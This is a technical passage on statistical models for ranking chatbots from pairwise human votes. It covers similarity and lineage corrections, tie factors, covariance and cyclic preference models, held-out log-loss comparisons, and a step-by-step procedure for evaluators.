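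Two less common training methods can fail even when trained on pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration use the chatbot's probability of writing an exact text in place of a separate reward. If 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another, inclusive learning trains the chatbot to make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If each idea has ten wordings, the chatbot expresses the first 60% of the time, as intended, but if the second has 100 wordings, that falls to 13%. Xu, Dong and colleagues infer that these methods would favour ideas that take longer to express, because longer answers have many more near-equivalent wordings.

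## Statistical models that correct for similarity

Leaderboards have to estimate results for many pairs of systems that judges have rarely or never compared. Several statistical models account for similarity in these estimates. Pairwise votes don't contain all the information these models need, so each model adds an assumption about how pairs differ. The corrections that work best on Arena votes use information from outside the votes, but most of their benefit comes from predicting ties better.

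### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

The most flexible correction gives each pair of systems its own multiplier k. Xing proves that the votes then can't determine the scores. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 72% of the time. An analyst can choose any scores that put A above B and B above C, then set

k(i,j) = (log-odds of i over j) / (s(i) − s(j)).

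The table shows two of the possible choices:

| Pair | Log-odds from the votes | k with scores 2, 1 and 0 | k with scores 10, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A over C | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Both choices reproduce all three win rates. In the first, A leads B by as much as B leads C. In the second, A's lead over B is nine times as large. Collecting more votes doesn't help to choose between them, because more votes only give more precise estimates of the same three log-odds. The votes do determine the order of the scores, since k can't be negative. But if each pair can also have its own bias towards one answer, the votes don't determine the order either.

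An analyst can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which pairs share a multiplier, as Bakshi and colleagues did with their family labels.

Correlated noise raises a similar problem. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study the general form of Thurstone's model, in which each option's noise can have any variance and any correlation with the other options' noise. They prove that, for three or more options, infinitely many versions of this model give the same win rate for every pair.

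When all options have equal scores, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations, so the win rates contain no information about the correlations. When the scores differ, the difficulty is that there are more unknowns than win rates. With three options, the win rates depend on two score gaps and three variances, one for the noise in each pair's comparison. Doubling all the gaps and quadrupling all the variances leaves the win rates unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary and four unknowns remain, but the votes provide only three win rates. With n options, there are n − 2 more unknowns than win rates.

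### What a third option adds

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also prove that choices among three options, together with choices from pairs, are enough to recover the scores and correlations, apart from shifts and changes of scale that never affect a choice. The proof begins by working out how often a judge would rank the options in each order:

P(A first, B second, C third) = P(B beats C) − P(B wins the menu of three).

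This holds because B beats C either when B is the best of the three or when A is the best and B comes second. The same subtraction gives the probabilities of the other five orders. The six probabilities add up to 100%, so five of them are independent, which is more than the four unknowns.

Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a unique answer, so the rest of the proof uses geometry. Only the differences between impressions matter, and three options have two independent differences, so each judgment is a point on a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of options, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each possible ranking of the options. The shares of points in the six wedges determine the centre and shape of the whole cloud, which in turn determine the scores and correlations. For more than three options, the proof combines results from overlapping trios.

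If two near-identical answers and a third, different answer have equal scores, each wins half of its pairwise comparisons. When judges choose among all three, a correlation of 0.47 between the near-identical answers raises the third answer's share from 33% to 38%, as in the nested logit. Detecting this difference reliably would take roughly 800 independent judgments.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues treat correlations as shared tastes and use them, along with a person's earlier choices, to predict what that person will like. A correlation estimated this way from pooled votes may also reflect the mix of prompts.

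### Multipliers based on family or text

Bakshi and colleagues built two small corrections. Both keep one score for each system and add two adjustments for each pair: a multiplier k on the score gap and a factor that makes ties more or less common.

The lineage correction uses a multiplier and a tie factor for each type of related pair. The tie factors are 1.40 for versions of the same model, 1.34 for sizes and 1.15 for same-lab pairs. If two equally strong unrelated systems tie 35% of the time, the factor of 1.40 raises the rate to 43% for two equally strong versions of the same model.

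The similarity correction replaces the family labels with measurements of the answers:

log k = b₁ × (similarity of wording) + b₂ × (difference in length) + b₃ × (similarity of formatting).

A second formula of the same form sets the tie factor, so this correction also has six parameters. An analyst can use it for two systems that nobody has compared, as long as both have answered some prompts. Unlike the lineage correction, it can also treat two unrelated systems as near-copies if they write alike.

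Both corrections assume that pairs with the same label or the same measurements are equally decisive, which can hide large differences between individual pairs.

### Learning similarity from the votes

A covariance model tries to learn from the votes which systems share noise. The version by Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, sets

logit P(i beats j) = (s(i) − s(j)) / √V(i,j), where V(i,j) = n(i) + n(j) + (distance between i and j on a map)².

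Here n(i) is the noise specific to system i. The map usually has three dimensions, so each system needs four numbers besides its score (three coordinates and n(i)), or 516 for 129 systems. Comparisons between systems that are close on the map have less noise, so the same score gap produces a more lopsided result. For example, if n is 1 for every system, two versions of a system at the same point have a V of 2, while two unrelated systems whose squared distance is 1.75 have a V of 3.75. The same score gap then counts √(3.75 / 2) = 1.37 times as much between the two versions as between the unrelated systems.

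Ameli and colleagues point out that different sets of correlations can give the same V for every pair, so they interpret V instead of the correlations. But the votes don't fully determine V either, because a win rate depends only on the gap divided by √V. The model works because the map has few dimensions, which limits how V can vary across the 3,455 pairs in their data.

They also used the fitted model to group systems, and the groups were tiers of strength. This was likely because they measured the distance between two systems as the score gap divided by √V, which is small whenever the systems are about equally good. The groups therefore don't show which systems write alike or share a developer. Including covariance changed the overall ranking more than the choice of tie model did, though the top systems kept much the same ranks.

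A model with one multiplier per pair is more flexible still. Bakshi and colleagues fitted such a model, adding a penalty for extreme values to get around the problem that Xing identified. The penalty makes the fit possible, but a pair without votes provides no data for estimating its multiplier.

### Models that allow cycles

None of the models so far can represent a cycle. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, allow for cycles by giving each answer coordinates instead of a single score. With two coordinates, x and y, their formula is

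logit P(i beats j) = x(i) × y(j) − y(i) × x(j).

If y is 1 for every answer, this reduces to x(i) − x(j), which is Bradley-Terry. If three answers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time, as in a noisy game of rock, paper, scissors. More pairs of coordinates allow more complicated patterns, and with enough pairs, the model can reproduce any table of win rates.

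Zhang and colleagues designed the model for training chatbots. A language model produces the coordinates by reading each answer once, so ten answers require ten readings, whereas judging every pair would require 45 comparisons. On test data built around cycles, their model predicted preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a similar model called blade-chest. Each competitor has one set of numbers for attack (the blade) and another for defence (the chest). In one version, the log-odds that competitor i beats competitor j depend on how well i's blade matches j's chest, minus how well j's blade matches i's chest.

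These models are useful if cycles are common. But the similarity effect doesn't require cycles, and the formulas don't make pairs of near-copies more decisive than other pairs. The models would have to learn that difference separately from each family's votes.

### Comparing only the most noticeable features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people judge a pair only on the features that differ most. Each item has a list of measured features, and the model keeps the t features with the largest differences:

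logit P(i beats j) = sum of weight × (difference between i and j) over those t features.

The model gives each feature one weight, which is the same for every pair, and has no separate score for each item, so it can make predictions about new items. An analyst can estimate a feature's weight only if that feature is among the most noticeable in enough pairs. Which features count as most noticeable depends on their units, so the analyst has to put them on comparable scales first.

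This model can reverse a verdict, as can Mellers and Biagini's explanation of choices between gambles. Suppose one answer is 3 points better on accuracy, while the other is 2 points better on clarity and 2 on completeness. If the three features have equal weights, the second answer is better overall by 1 point. But a judge who notices only the largest difference will favour the first.

Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of how compact US electoral districts look. They fitted it to 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, using 27 features of each district, then checked its ranking against rankings by other people. In six of seven tests, it agreed with them better than a model that always used every feature. The rank correlation was 0.48 for their model and 0.20 for the other in one of those six tests, and 0.14 against 0.20 in the seventh. The model had no clear advantage at predicting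 which of two shoes people would call sportier, pointier, more open or more comfortable.

One trio of districts shows that noticeable differences and similarity can have opposite effects. People always judged A, which had the more regular outline, more compact than B. They picked B over C only 67% of the time, and those two looked alike in many ways. On Arena, votes between similar systems are more lopsided than the systems' scores imply. B and C may have been about equally compact, so the two results don't conflict.

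### Length control and style control

Length control and style control address a different problem. They add a term for the difference in style between two answers:

logit P(i beats j) = s(i) − s(j) + b × (style of i − style of j).

Arena's style control uses length and formatting features. AlpacaEval's length control uses a term for the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

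The added style term raises the predicted win rate of the longer or more heavily formatted answer, and removing it can change a system's score. The term doesn't change the weight the model gives to a score gap. If two answers have identical formatting and a score gap of 0.5, the style term is zero and the model predicts a 62% win rate, whether the answers are near-copies or have nothing else in common. If the model multiplied the score gap by 1.37 for near-copies, it would predict 66%.

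An analyst can use both adjustments in the same model. If adding style control lowered the multiplier towards 1, formatting would probably account for much of the similarity effect.

### Using similarity to make judges agree

Another method, UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), uses the similarity of answers to reduce disagreement between language-model judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, start from the Elo rule, which updates a system's rating after each comparison:

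new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is normally 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the update. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and replaces the 1 or 0 with a number in between. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and how similar each is to the judge's own answer. The researchers trained the network without human votes, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

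K controls how far one verdict moves the ratings, unlike the decisiveness multiplier k. The expected result still depends only on the difference between the two ratings. UDA can therefore give a comparison between near-copies more or less weight, but it doesn't predict that their results will be more lopsided.

On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63%, which it was trained to do. The ratings' average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is stronger evidence that UDA improves them. UDA may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

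The table compares the models by how many numbers they have to estimate for 129 systems, apart from the usual scores:

| Model | Extra numbers | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage or similarity correction | 6, including 3 for ties | More decisive votes and more ties for pairs of a known kind |
| Covariance with a three-dimensional map | 516 | Decisiveness that depends on positions learned from votes |
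| General preference model with four coordinates | 516 | Cycles and other failures of the product rule |
| One multiplier per pair | Up to 8,256 | Any set of win rates without cycles |
| Salient features | One weight per feature, instead of scores | Pairs that people judge on different features |
| Style control | One per style feature | Preferences for longer or more formatted answers |

### Predicting held-out votes

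Adding parameters to a model never worsens its fit to the votes used to estimate it, so a fair comparison needs votes that were not used for estimation. Bakshi and colleagues compared their corrections with the covariance model, the general preference model and the model with one multiplier per pair. They measured predictions by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome. Lower values are better, and they are reported in millinats (thousandths of a nat).

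Plain Bradley-Terry scores, with an allowance for ties, have a log loss of about 1,050 millinats per vote. Giving a win, a loss and a tie a probability of one third each would give 1,099. Individual votes are hard to predict, so even a good model of Arena votes is only slightly better than guessing.

The researchers held out votes in three ways: a random fifth of all votes, every vote for a fifth of the pairs, and votes cast after the training period. The table shows how much the lineage correction reduced log loss in the 2023–24 data and the similarity correction did in the 2025 data, in millinats per vote:

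| Held-out votes | 2023–24, all votes | 2023–24, related systems | 2025, all votes | 2025, related systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.96 | 6.6 | 1.70 | 8.3 |
| Unseen pairs | 1.13 | 8.4 | 0.78 | 3.6 |
| Later votes | 0.58 | 11.2 | 1.25 | 5.0 |

The gains are larger for related systems because the lineage correction treats unrelated pairs as the reference. The models that learned similarity from the votes alone gained at most 0.2 millinats overall and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on unseen pairs. Adding the six lineage parameters to the covariance model raised its gain on random 2023–24 votes to 1.00 millinats, about the same as the lineage correction alone. The family labels therefore contributed much more than the hundreds of parameters learned from votes.

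The comparison is less conclusive about which measure of similarity is best. Measured similarity did better than family labels on the 2025 votes, but the researchers had developed the measures on the same data.

### Ties account for most of the gain

Almost all of the improvement comes from predicting ties. The tie factors alone produced 0.91 of the 0.96 millinats gained on random 2023–24 votes, and 6.3 of the 6.6 gained among related systems.

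Using the multipliers without the tie factors hardly changed the overall log loss. In Davidson's model, a larger multiplier also makes ties slightly rarer, so the model predicts wins better but ties worse.

The results from Ameli and colleagues show a similar imbalance, though they measured log loss on the same votes they used to fit their models. Adding covariance to a model with one tie parameter reduced the loss by 0.6 millinats per vote. Giving each system 20 numbers to describe its ties reduced it by 4.5 millinats but took five times as many parameters.

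To isolate the multipliers' effect, Bakshi and colleagues measured log loss only on decided votes between related systems. The multipliers reduced it by 0.29 millinats on random votes (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43) and by 0.22 on unseen pairs (0.03 to 0.41). On later votes the reduction was 0.14, but the interval included zero (−0.33 to 0.51).

The improvement is easier to see in the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too close to even. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 1.09 means the actual log-odds are 9% larger than predicted. For related systems in the random 2023–24 votes, plain scores had a slope of 1.09 (1.06 to 1.14), and the multipliers reduced it to 1.04 (1.00 to 1.08). Adding the tie factors reduced it to 0.98.

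On later votes, the full correction reduced the slope from 1.05 with plain scores to 0.93, so the predictions went from slightly too cautious to slightly too confident.

### Frozen corrections on new systems

A developer would want to estimate the correction once and reuse it for future systems. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the lineage correction on the 2023–24 votes and kept it fixed. They scored the 2025 systems using only votes between unrelated systems, then used those scores and the correction to predict votes between related ones. They specified the test before running it, but had already analysed the 2025 votes for other purposes.

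The result was inconclusive. The main measure, log loss on decided votes, improved by 0.14 millinats, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68. When ties were included, the gain was 9.7, with an interval from −0.5 to 19.3. The tie factors alone clearly helped, here and in three similar tests on systems that appeared late in the 2023–24 data.

In these tests, the win rates predicted from plain scores were too close to even, with slopes from 1.03 to 1.11. The fixed lineage multipliers overcorrected, lowering the slopes to between 0.88 and 0.95. A similarity correction from the summer 2024 release did better on the 2025 votes, moving the slope from 1.11 to 1.00 and reducing the typical error in predicted win rates from 3.1 to 2.8 percentage points. But its improvement in log loss on decided votes was also too uncertain to establish a benefit.

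Afterwards, the researchers looked for the cause of the overcorrection. With a single multiplier for all related pairs, the best value was 1.11 for the 2025 systems and 1.10 for one group of new systems in the earlier data, lower than the 1.15 and 1.17 estimated from older votes. Errors in the new systems' scores were too small to explain the difference.

One possible reason is that the original fit estimates the scores and multipliers together, which appeared to raise the multiplier by two or three hundredths. The effect of similarity may also have changed over time. Neither explanation is established, because the differences are within the margin of error.

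### Why log loss hardly changes

Log loss is a poor way to detect a small correction near 50%. If a pair has a score gap of g and the right multiplier is k, using the multiplier reduces the expected log loss per decided vote by about

(k − 1)² × g² / 8.

Both k − 1 and g are usually less than 1, and squaring them makes them much smaller. For related systems on Arena, the gap g is typically about 0.5. At that gap, a multiplier k of 1.1 raises the predicted win rate from 62.2% to 63.4% but reduces log loss by only 0.3 millinats. Most intervals in the tests on new systems were two to five millinats wide, too wide to show a gain this small.

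By a rough calculation that assumes all votes are independent and all gaps are 0.5, the analyst would need about 50,000 decided votes between related systems to detect the reduction in log loss reliably, and about 13,000 to show that the calibration slope differs from 1. The 2025 release has 10,328 such votes.

Xing's analysis of an earlier Arena release suggests that even a perfect model of each pair's win rate would reduce log loss only slightly compared with giving each system a single score. After allowing for chance, the best single scores had an average log loss about 0.0013 bits (0.9 millinats) per decided vote higher than the true win rates.

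The correction can be important even if it improves log loss only slightly. Log loss measures how well a model predicts individual votes, which are mostly unpredictable. A developer choosing between two versions wants to know the win rate, and an error of one or two percentage points can matter when the versions are close.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who can collect new judgments should rely on the design of the comparison first and use a statistical correction only for what remains:

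1. Compare the main candidates directly, on the same prompts. A 95% interval of plus or minus five percentage points takes about 400 decided votes if the result is close, and plus or minus three points takes about 1,100. These figures assume independent votes, so repeated judgments of one prompt don't count in full.

2. Show every pair of answers in both orders, and report how often the verdict changed as well as the win rate.

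3. Report wins, losses and ties as separate numbers, and keep any "both are bad" verdicts separate from ordinary ties.

4. Measure how similar the answers are for each pair of systems. Similarity of wording is a reasonable first choice, averaged over the prompts. It also helps to subtract each system's usual similarity to others, so that a system with a very ordinary style doesn't seem closely related to everything. If one candidate is much more similar to the baseline than another, don't rank the two by their win rates against it.

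5. Add menus of three answers if the correlations themselves matter, for example when people will choose among several answers and a reward model will learn from their choices. Match the menus and balance the positions as Bakshi and colleagues did, and repeat each menu enough times to calculate the odds within each prompt.

6. Fit a multiplier only if there are many related pairs from several families, along with unrelated pairs to serve as the reference. For a single pair with a known score gap of g, the standard error of k is about 2 / (g × √votes). With a gap of 0.5, a standard error of 0.1 takes 1,600 decided votes. With a gap of 0.2, it takes 10,000. Families also differ from one another, so calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole families. Then check the calibration slope on pairs that played no part in the fit.

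If an evaluator has too little data for the last step and cannot compare two related systems directly, they can give a range instead of a corrected figure. Suppose plain scores imply that a new version would win 60% of decided votes against the old one. The multiplier of about 1.1 that suited new systems best would raise this to 61%, and the original estimate of 1.37 for versions would raise it to 64%.
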